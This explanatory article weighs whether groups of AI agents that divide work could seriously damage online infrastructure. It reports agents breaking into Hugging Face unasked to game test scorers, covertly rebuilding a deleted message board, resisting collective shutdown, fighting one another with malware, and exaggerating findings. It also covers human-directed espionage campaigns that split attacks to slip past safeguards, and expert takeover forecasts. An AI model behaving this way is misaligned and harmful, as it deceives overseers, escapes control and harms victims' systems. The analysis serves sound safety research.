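# Can AI agents that divide work among themselves seriously damage online infrastructure?

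## AI agents, divided work and the online systems at risk

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Developers now also split large jobs among groups of agents, which work on the parts at the same time and pass results to one another. Companies use such groups to write software, search the web and test their own defences. The same skills can be used to break into computers, and in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that stores AI models and data for much of the industry. People who study agents disagree about how much harm such groups could do to the systems the internet runs on, and about whether anyone would have to order it.

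*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in three steps. The agent chooses an action based on its history *h*, which holds its instructions and everything that has happened so far. This is written α = π(*h*), where π is the model's way of choosing. The environment returns an observation, *o* = E(α). The agent then adds the action and the observation to its history and repeats the loop. For example, an agent looking for faults in a program might first search for a certain word, receive a list of five files, and then open one of them. A run is one agent's work on one assigned task, from start to stop. A hundred runs may all use the same model, in which case they will tend to miss the same things.

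### One job, three arrangements

Suppose the program has 400 files and there are four agents to read them.

Four independent agents check 100 files each and exchange nothing. Each writes a list of faults, and a script joins the lists. This is fast, and no agent can mislead another. But suppose one file outputs a date in a format that another file cannot read, and different agents check the two files. Each file looks fine by itself, so all four agents will probably miss the fault. A false alarm also goes straight into the joined list, because no agent reviews it.

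A fifth agent can act as coordinator. It first looks over the program's layout, decides that the payment code needs two readers and the help pages none, and assigns the parts. When a helper reports an odd date, the coordinator can send another helper to the file where that date ends up, or order a second look before accepting the finding. But the coordinator works from the helpers' summaries and never sees most of what they saw. If it misjudges the layout, it sends all the helpers to the wrong files.

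When agents work as equals through a shared message board, none of them assigns the tasks. Each agent posts notes to claim files and report anything strange, and reads what the others have posted. An agent that hits an unexplained crash can find another agent's note about a date format and connect the two without anyone having planned it. A mistaken note can make several agents waste effort, but removing any one agent would not end the work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) treats agents as one system if they interact through direct messages or only by changing a shared environment, so an ordinary shared folder can serve as the board.

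Agents divide work in the strict sense when they take different parts of a job and use one another's results. This happens only in the setups with a coordinator or a message board, not when four agents work independently.

Kim and colleagues compared these arrangements, along with a lone agent and a hybrid, in 260 configurations across six sets of test tasks, from web browsing to software engineering. They held the tools, instructions and computing budget constant. Errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a coordinator, which caught some of them before they reached the final answer. Whether a group beat a lone agent depended on the task. A coordinated group did 80.8% better on financial analysis that could be split into parts, while independent agents did 70% worse on planning tasks in which every step depends on the one before. Agents that exchanged messages as equals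 did 9.2% better on web browsing. Adding agents tended to lower performance where a lone agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

Kim and colleagues attribute this result to a "coordination tax". A lone agent sees its whole history, while agents in a group see only extracts of one another's histories, and every extract leaves out some information. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the statistical model behind the general pattern accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, and none of the six sets is a hacking test. Still, the result counts against the assumption that danger must grow in proportion to the number of agents.

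Schroeder de Witt looks at groups of agents from a security perspective and is more worried. He argues that interacting agents can develop behaviour, including coordinated attacks and chains of failures, that nobody could predict by examining each agent alone. Each agent's share of an attack may look innocent to an overseer who sees only that share. His paper is mainly a survey and a research agenda, and it argues that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

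### The systems underneath

Online infrastructure means the shared systems that other services depend on. It comes in layers, and a failure in a lower layer usually takes down the layers above it.

The lowest layer of online infrastructure consists of cables, data centres and the electricity that powers them. The next layer includes routing, in which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Cloud platforms sit above that and rent out computing and storage; Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest. Many companies also use an outside sign-in service to check passwords and identities. Their programmers download ready-made components from software repositories, and their machines accept automatic updates from suppliers. The top layer consists of the services people know by name, such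 as a shop, a bank or a hospital's appointment system.

Many services depend on a few suppliers because a big provider can usually do the work better and more cheaply. A small firm cannot run data centres in three countries, and it would be unwise to write its own encryption. But when thousands of firms make this sensible choice, they end up with the same handful of suppliers, often without knowing it. A bank may pay for two cloud platforms as a precaution and then discover that its systems on both rely on one sign-in service, or on one small component that a few volunteers maintain. Several of the widest outages of recent years began with a single faulty update or setting at a shared supplier, with no attacker involved.

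An attacker gains different things at different layers. A credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) stolen from an administrator of a sign-in service may open hundreds of customers' accounts. Altered code in a popular component reaches every program that includes it. This is what people usually mean by a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. Because many systems share the same services and components, defenders can also close a hole for everybody at once if they find it in time.

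### Measuring the damage

An intruder in a hospital's computer systems can do three kinds of damage. Copying patient records breaches their confidentiality, though every ward keeps working. Changing the records compromises their integrity, so a doctor can no longer trust the blood type on the screen. Shutting the systems down makes them unavailable. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, uses much the same categories, defining an incident as an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services.

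The three kinds of damage differ in how easily they can be repaired. An outage ends when engineers restore the system, and the loss usually stops growing then. A stolen key is easy enough to replace, but nobody can undo the copying of records. Altered data may be the hardest to repair, because someone has to work out when the changes began and whether the backups contain them.

For disruption, a scale of four steps is enough:

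1. A break-in without disruption. The intruder gets access and perhaps copies data, but everything keeps running.
2. One service down. A single company or website stops working, and its own customers suffer.
3. Many organisations down. A shared supplier fails, or the same attack hits many victims together.
4. A long outage of essential services, such as hospitals, payments, power or communications, with no quick substitute.

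Serious harm means a loss of service, data or control that reaches many organisations or an essential service, or that is slow and costly to reverse. It normally begins at step 3 of the scale. Because the scale measures disruption, it understates theft and tampering. An attack in which an intruder quietly gains control of a major software repository is still at step 1, even though the harm may already be serious.

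The EU's AI Act sets a different threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left this definition unchanged.

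The word "irreversible" there narrows what qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a disruption of social and economic activities as serious, but it reserves "irreversible" for such things as destroyed equipment with no ready replacement, or essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. On that reading, a cloud failure that stops thousands of companies for two days would not qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure, though it stands at step 3. Even a step 4 outage might not, unless it also killed someone or seriously harmed property. The permanent corruption of a civil registry would qualify, even without an outage. The guidance is a draft, and the Commission wrote it for "high-risk" systems such as those used in recruitment or medicine, so it is only a rough guide to how regulators would treat a group of general-purpose agents.

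California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evading the control of its developer or user.

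A step 3 outage could plausibly cost a billion dollars, although a day's lost sales may not count as damage to property. The bigger gap concerns who or what caused the damage. If a criminal gang closely supervises its agents throughout an attack, the cyberattack clause does not apply. If an agent wipes a shared database by mistake, no clause applies unless the agent had also escaped someone's control. The European definition depends mostly on the outcome, while California's also depends on the cause, so a disaster could meet either definition without meeting the other.

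### Directed, unrequested or accidental

An AI agent may break into another company's computers because access would help with a task that its user thought harmless. The break-in may take twenty steps, each chosen to get the agent further in. Calling it either "intentional" or "accidental" is misleading, because no person ordered it but the agent's actions were aimed at getting in.

Official documents tend to offer two categories for this kind of harm, malicious use and malfunction. SB 53's findings refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and list loss of control among the examples without placing it in either category. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by an international panel, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. In that summary,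 the malfunctions include fabricated information and incorrect code, which have little in common with a group of agents breaking into a company.

Three categories fit the cases better. In a directed attack, a person chose the target or aim, even if agents carried out most of the attack. An unrequested attack is a deliberate intrusion by agents that no person asked for. "Deliberate" here describes how the actions fit together, not whether an agent has intentions as a person does. An accident is damage that no person or agent aimed to cause, such as when an agent deletes the wrong storage while tidying up, or when many agents that share a model make the same bad change on the same day.

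One incident can fall into more than one category. Suppose a person tells agents to attack company A, and the agents break into company B to reach it, without being told to. The attack on A is directed, and the attack on B is unrequested. If the agents then overload B's servers and crash them, the crash is an accident, even though it happened during an attack.

### Where people disagree

There are four main views of the danger. The first is that agents will do serious damage without being told to, the second is that people will direct agents to do it, the third is that accidents will cause it, and the fourth is that the damage will stay limited.

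Traces of all four views appear in the anonymous comments in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts. One participant expects millions of agents to produce "emergent patterns/behavior we never foresaw or intended", which could mean unrequested attacks or accidents. Another fears both misuse, because it can rapidly scale up cyberattacks, and "cascading failures" that happen too fast for humans to intervene. A third says that "proper controls" on AI systems in use can mitigate coordinated cyberattacks. These are single comments, so they don't show how many experts hold each view.

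The view that damage will stay limited had strong support at the start of 2026. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, found that fully "autonomous attacks remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. The break-in at Hugging Face came a few months later, and anyone who still holds this view needs a reason other than agents failing partway through an attack.

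The disagreement is over three questions of fact. The first is whether agents that divide the work are more capable attackers than the same number working alone. This matters to every side, because a criminal gang would benefit from it as much as a runaway group of agents. The second is whether agents organise attacks that nobody asked for, and whether they would do so outside the unusual conditions of a test. If they do, researchers would still have to show that coordination is the cause. A lone agent with the same model and task might have done the same thing, in which case limiting communication between agents would fix little. The third is how often attacks get from step 1 to step 3. People who expect limited damage can accept that agents will break into a great many places and still doubt that a break-in often grows into a wide outage.

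## The view that agents will do serious damage without being told to

People who hold this view expect agents to break into other people's systems when that helps them reach a goal that training has given them, such as a high score on a test, and mostly not out of malice towards humanity. They think this behaviour is growing quickly in scale and skill, and they doubt that developers can contain it for much longer.

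Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She later explained that the typical earlier incident involved a single agent that found a way to edit its test or read the answers. By July 2026, hundreds of agents were cooperating on cheating projects that outlasted any one run. She argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and she expected them to have the skill for it within about six months. Such a group could bring in newer models and weaken the monitoring that might expose it, and it would gain more control as the company handed more of its work to agents.

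A hidden operation of this kind would be serious harm even at step 1 of the disruption scale, so Cotra's case doesn't require a wide outage. But it relies on a forecast at every stage, and "more than 50%" is her impression, since nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company. The agents' aims would also have to change. Cotra says the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, because they were focused on fooling an automated scorer.

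In CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, asks what anyone should expect from much more powerful models if a developer can't contain one of today's ability. The attack did real harm even though no person was involved in it or intended it. He wants better assessment of the models that companies use internally, before they release them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a similar worry in the same article. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to get help from people by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them.

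The containment failure that Hobbhahn relies on is weak evidence about what would happen with the usual safeguards on. William Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. But companies need to run tests like this to find out what their models can do, so the most capable models will regularly operate with the fewest restraints.

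Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in a September essay that within six to twelve months a more capable "swarm" (a large group of agents) could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes the essay. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, thinks a swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he writes that the July agents followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that they didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

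Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most detailed reasons for thinking that groups of agents might acquire what is missing.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Hammond, Chan and colleagues raised this worry before the incidents, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), where they compared a group of AI systems to a termite colony. One termite can't build a mound, and it would be odd to say it is trying to, but the colony builds mounds very well. Their example from computing is moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only promotes engaging posts or filters out unwanted ones, but together they might steadily push users' politics in one direction. Hammond and colleagues count a group as having a goal if assuming it has one helps to predict what it does. They admitted that the subject was speculative and that they knew of no case in which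 advanced agents had formed a clearly dangerous collective.

Schroeder de Witt gave a similar warning, based mostly on evidence from games. In one game, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to exploit ramps and boxes in ways that nobody had planned. In another, agents learned to win their teammates' trust and then betray them, though no one had explicitly trained them to deceive. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that the dangers described in both papers had occurred.

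Anderson begins by claiming that the safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over to a group. One such property is corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. For example, ten agents might each stop immediately when told to, but also take over any task that a stopped agent left unfinished. An operator who stopped them one at a time would never stop the job, even though every agent obeyed. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. Makins and colleagues demonstrated a similar weakness in monitoring agents one at a time, using harmful jobs split into parts.

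Agents in a group may also encourage one another. In July some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to carry on with the attack. Anderson cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have influenced only agents that were already inclined to misbehave. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the underlying model did alone. If the same is true of hacking, tests of single agents will understate the danger. Developers publish very few tests of groups. When Anderson wrote, he could find only two examples in the reports that companies release with their models: some basic tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a contest in which agents compete to make money.

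Hammond and colleagues note that using several agents can also make a system more robust, because one agent can catch another's failure. Schroeder de Witt describes an experiment in a simulated chemical laboratory, where a malicious instruction could pass between seven agents and end in an explosion. When researchers gave the agents a false memory of refusing such an instruction and warning the others, the share of trials without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 90%. The agents remained just as willing to accept unusual but harmless requests.

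### Many copies, one mistake

Anderson thinks that AI agents can fail on a large scale even if they don't have one hidden aim that they pursue everywhere, as agents do in much writing about dangerous AI. A model may behave well in most situations and badly in one, for instance when it can't pass a test honestly. If thousands of its copies meet that situation together, many of them could start behaving badly within a short time. So when developers argue that a model is safe, evidence that it has no consistent hidden goal does not rule out a failure that depends on the situation.

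Anderson sees two ways for such a failure to spread, one of which is through messages between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues of networks of up to a million agents, in which a single doctored image led agents to pass on harmful instructions during their normal exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. Because an attacker planted the image, the study is better evidence of how fast harmful instructions spread than of whether agents would start spreading them on their own. Anderson also reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, though Anderson suspects that realistic spreading is hard to simulate.

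Bad behaviour can also spread without messages if agents that work in the same company's code, or read the same popular website, all meet the feature that sets it off. Hammond and colleagues say the agents might react alike because training a leading model is so expensive that many agents will run on a few similar models. Anderson therefore wants the model that watches over a group to differ from the models in it, and preferably to come from a different family.

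A simple calculation shows what correlation changes. Take 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The average number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 per day, whether or not the failures are linked. The chances of a good or a terrible day are very different, though:

| Agents that fail that day | Failures independent | Failures fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
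| One | 36.8% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 26.4% | 0% |
| Ten to 999 | about 0.00001% | 0% |
| All 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% |

Full correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure on a given day from 63% to 0.1%, but it also means that when one agent fails, they all do. If the odds stayed the same, that would happen about once in three years.

Whether correlated failures are worse than the same average number of independent ones depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If 1,000 failing agents do exactly 1,000 times the damage of one, the average damage is the same. Correlation is worse if defenders can deal with one intruder but not with a thousand, or if the failing agents help one another. But when every copy shares a flaw, developers can find it by testing any one copy and then fix it in all of them. The test has to reproduce the situation that triggers the flaw, though,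 and developers may not think of that situation.

Real groups fall between the two columns. CBS News puts the number of agents on the July message board at about 1,200, of which 700 took part in the attack, so roughly four in ten did not. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* reports that some agents refused to join what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". Others may never have had the chance to take part.

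### Would groups become more ambitious?

Correlation could make a failure large, but it would not give agents goals beyond a better score. Anderson argues that groups that escape human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

Groups of agents would tend to form around ambitious goals, because such a goal takes more computing power, skill and access than one agent has, so an agent pursuing it is likely to get stuck and seek help. This fits the July agents, which mainly sought out others after they got stuck. But an agent can get stuck on a modest goal too, and CBS News reports that some of the July agents had impossible tasks. Anderson expects that as agents improve, they will get stuck only on the most ambitious goals. That seems doubtful while developers keep writing harder tests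 for better models, because agents with no aim beyond passing those tests will keep getting stuck.

Drift would happen inside an existing group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, an agent with a more ambitious goal has more reason to seek influence over its peers, so that goal may spread further. Anderson calls this more speculative and says it is still unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily after accounting for how hard agents push them. An agent busy with its own task also has a reason to ignore an unfamiliar agent's ambitious plan. But OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer to other agents, which would weaken that resistance.

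OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. Anderson infers that groups which survive such events will be more covert and persistent, and therefore more ambitious. The inference to ambition is weak, because a group that only wants better test scores can also hide well and start again after every interruption. A group with larger aims has to do more, which gives it more chances of getting caught, so removing the groups that people notice might even favour less ambitious ones.

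Selection also requires something to pass from one group of agents to the next, and an agent's history is normally lost when its run ends. Notes on a message board can survive, as can accounts of an incident that end up in training data. Anderson expects the July attack to appear in the training data of future models, but he doesn't expect this to have a large effect.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on selection among language models. Agents played a repeated game that tested their willingness to cooperate, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, GPT-4 groups began at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The models are old and the game is simple, but the same kind of selection led to different results in different models, which counts against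 any general rule about its effects.

Anderson himself calls the Hugging Face incident "mixed evidence" for growing ambition. The agents sought partners when stuck and rebuilt their means of communication, but throughout the attack they kept to what he calls an unambitious goal, doing well on their tests. He expects the pressures towards ambition to strengthen as agents become more capable.

There is firmer evidence that groups of agents will get better at working together, whatever their goals. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had jointly solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Results like that give developers a reason to train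 agents to cooperate.

Agents can also do harm by fighting one another, even when they share no goal. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents shared a codebase but had conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to malware that copied itself. But developers can remove some of these habits. Anthropic traced Claude's lying and illegal cartels in the money-making contest to particular kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

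### What "eventually" requires

One could also argue that companies will start so many runs that serious harm must happen eventually, even if it is extremely unlikely in any one run.

If each run independently has probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance that *n* runs all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is 63% after a million runs and 95% after three million, and it approaches certainty with more runs.

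The formula assumes that *p* never changes, that the runs are independent, and that defenders learn nothing from earlier incidents. If the risk varies, the chance of at least one disaster is approximately 1 − e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the small risks in all the runs. This chance approaches 1 only if *S* grows without limit.

Suppose that *S* is 1 for the first million runs, and that defenders then halve the risk for each further million. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, never exceeds 2, so the chance of a disaster never rises above about 86%, however many runs follow. If the first million runs contribute only 0.1, the ceiling is 18%. But if they contribute 1 and better agents double the risk with each further million, the total reaches 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 after three million runs, and the chance of a disaster is 99.9%. Whether a disaster is eventually almost certain therefore depends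 on whether defenders can reduce the risk faster than new runs and better agents add to it.

With the same *p*, runs that tend to fail together are less likely than independent runs to cause any disaster in a given period, but a disaster is larger when it happens, as with the 1,000 agents.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows *p* for a wide outage, and the number of minor break-ins is a poor guide to it. After breaking in, an agent would still have to continue once it had what it broke in for, reach a system that many organisations share, and disable that system before anyone stopped it. If one run in a thousand leads to a break-in, a million runs will produce about 1,000 break-ins. A wide outage then has about a 10% chance of happening if one break-in in 10,000 causes one, and is practically certain if one in ten does.

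The agents' goals affect those later odds. An agent that breaks in to look for information needs the servers to stay up. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said the July attack left Hugging Face's services available. Amodei's botnet would also need most of its hijacked machines to keep working, at least until someone or something used them to do damage. If agents like these cause serious harm, the first sign may well be that operators have lost control of systems that still seem to run normally.

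A record without a wide outage would offer only limited reassurance. After *n* runs with no such outage, the risk per run could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A million runs without an outage can't rule out a risk of three in a million per run, and at that rate the next million would have a 95% chance of causing at least one. Those later runs would probably also use more capable agents.

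## The view that people will direct the damage

Some people expect most of the damage to come from attacks that people direct. Their prediction doesn't depend on agents becoming more ambitious. Agents that aim only at a better test score may never try to bring down a network, but a person who wants it down can tell them to. In their view, states and criminals have always had too few skilled people to do all the harm they want to do, and agents could end that shortage.

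Many who hold this view work in threat intelligence, the job of tracking who attacks whom and how. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion after its own agents broke into Hugging Face without orders. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI predicts that attackers will refine groups of autonomous agents and deliberately use them to attack organisations. It calls such attacks a "credible near-term threat" and expects them to be more sophisticated than the one its agents carried out. Agents can follow more leads at once than a human attacker can, build on one another's discoveries, and combine several weaknesses that each look harmless alone to break in.

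The July attack is better evidence of what agents can do than of what attackers will do, because an unreleased model carried out most of it and an attacker would need to get hold of something comparable. The evidence that attackers are moving toward such attacks comes from campaigns that AI companies, security firms and one government have uncovered.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful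 intrusions, or about one target in six if a handful means about five.

A person began each attack by entering a target. A program the group had built then used Claude as a coordinator to break the attack into small technical jobs and give them to sub-agents. One might look for weaknesses, another might test whether a stolen password worked, and another might extract data. The program tracked progress and combined the results, so the group could attack several targets at once and resume an attack days later. Splitting a harmful job this way can also hide its purpose from safeguards.

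Each stage gave the attackers something the next one needed. A survey of the target's systems showed where a break-in might work, and the break-in gave access to passwords and keys. The attackers used these to get into more systems, including databases, and the agents sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The agents also kept written records so that a different operator could take over. Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its lasting access to other teams.

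People made the decisions between these stages. They approved the move from surveying a target to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials to get further into the target's systems, and chose which data to take and keep. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, the agents spent two to six hours working on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

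Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the hands-on work, judging by the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. This is a measure of labour, so it is little evidence of who was in control. A person who spends five minutes approving a break-in still decides whether it happens. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate may leave out planning and programming that people did elsewhere.

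Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which slowed them down, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have had little chance to check Anthropic's account. AI CERTs mentions unnamed researchers who urge caution because independent validation is limited. Validation is hard because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, who may have been able to confirm parts of the story privately. It also has a commercial interest in concluding that defenders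 need models like Claude, although admitting that spies used its product is bad publicity.

In June 2026, three Anthropic employees returned to the case in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which adds that GTG-1002 compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 known attack techniques. Dozens of users whom the employees rated a medium risk each used about as many, but GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score because its agents could chain those techniques into a complete operation. The paper draws on the same company's data, so it doesn't provide the independent validation that was requested, and the figure of 80–90% is still Anthropic's own claim. Evidence that has emerged since makes it easier to believe the broader claim that agents did most of the work in a real campaign while people approved the main steps.

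### Directed attacks in 2026

Taiwan has confirmed that hackers used AI agents to help attack its government agencies in July 2026. According to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), the Ministry of Digital Affairs said the attack came from overseas and combined manual work with help from AI agents such as OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. The ministry named no country and said the agencies had dealt with the incident.

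Most of the detail comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that says it recovered the agents' entire workspace. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers ran up to eight sub-agents at a time, each with its own target or technique, in 12 waves over about four days. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they obtained at least 85 user accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then turned to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. At the nuclear agency, Blanchard and Satter mention only a scan for weaknesses, not a break-in.

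Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. It works with governments and operators of critical infrastructure, as SecurityBrief Asia notes, so it has a reason to stress the danger. SecureWorld described the attack as fully autonomous, but the ministry described a mix of manual and agent work. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code-security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that somebody still "had to choose who to attack" and give the agents an objective.

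Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) documents more attacks of this kind among operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most worrying for online infrastructure involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. With AI agents doing nearly all of the work, one affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. The affiliate also took sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

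A breach like that stays at step 1 of the disruption scale, but it counts as serious harm because it reaches so many organisations. In another supplier breach, an attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations. Agents seem to have played a smaller part in that breach, with Claude helping the attacker understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying data.

Agents also worked in groups for Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work of surveying targets and exploring networks after a break-in among many sub-agents. The agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions so that each new session could continue where the last one had stopped. The group took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia and showed that it could change a retailer's live systems. In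 one month, another set of agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's maker) in network equipment, though these may not all be real, because Claude has a habit of exaggerating.

Attackers have found ways to reduce the trouble such mistakes cause. The Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence for their findings. A Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days had findings retested before they went into a report. In Taiwan, according to Security Buzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days*, the agents ranked their leads and discarded some false ones. Kim and colleagues saw a similar benefit from coordinators in ordinary work. But none of the attack cases includes a comparison with agents working separately, so we can't tell from them how much of the attackers' success came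 from dividing the work.

Outsiders can partly check the case of a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Agents did much of the work, from setting up fake websites to rebuilding malware that security products had flagged, while a person chose each target. Anthropic says the evidence fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation associated with the Russian state. In July 2026, Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report includes technical traces for several of its cases, unlike the company's report on GTG-1002.

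Anthropic says people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It adds that the attacks in which agents had the most freedom were not always the worst, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. The company argues that autonomy mainly lets an attacker work faster and more cheaply against more victims. Matt Hartman, an executive at the technology group Merlin, makes the same point about Taiwan in Security Buzz, where he says that "the economics" matter, not the autonomy.

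Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and most malicious use looks less dramatic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because the company had enough detail about them. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network, which an intruder usually has to do to reach anything that many organisations share. But the share of accounts they rated a medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of that increase, and the ratings are Anthropic's own.

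Agents left to attack by themselves can still fail badly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking operator who gave a task to an agent running on the DeepSeek model in May 2026. As far as the recovered records show, the operator then left it alone. After its first plan failed, the agent picked a more widely used product and found 25,209 copies of it exposed online in China. It sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions. It couldn't get into any of them because the part it needed was behind a login. The same operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

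The agent then mistakenly opened the operator's entire workspace to the internet, which let Unit 42 study it. Unit 42 still thinks the attack only narrowly failed, because targets with weaker settings would have let the agent in. That is a reasonable warning for anyone who runs such systems, but it also means that ordinary precautions stopped an agent that had done the earlier stages in minutes.

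### What attackers want

An attacker's motive affects whether a break-in leads to an outage. Spies usually want quiet access, and an outage would cut off their information and bring in engineers who might find them. GTG-1002 and the Russian-speaking group both fit this pattern. Their victims may still suffer serious losses, especially if the stolen records identify soldiers or officials.

Some extortionists lock their victims' systems and charge for the key, which causes an immediate outage. Others copy the data and threaten to publish it, which works just as well if the systems keep running. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used the second method. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay.

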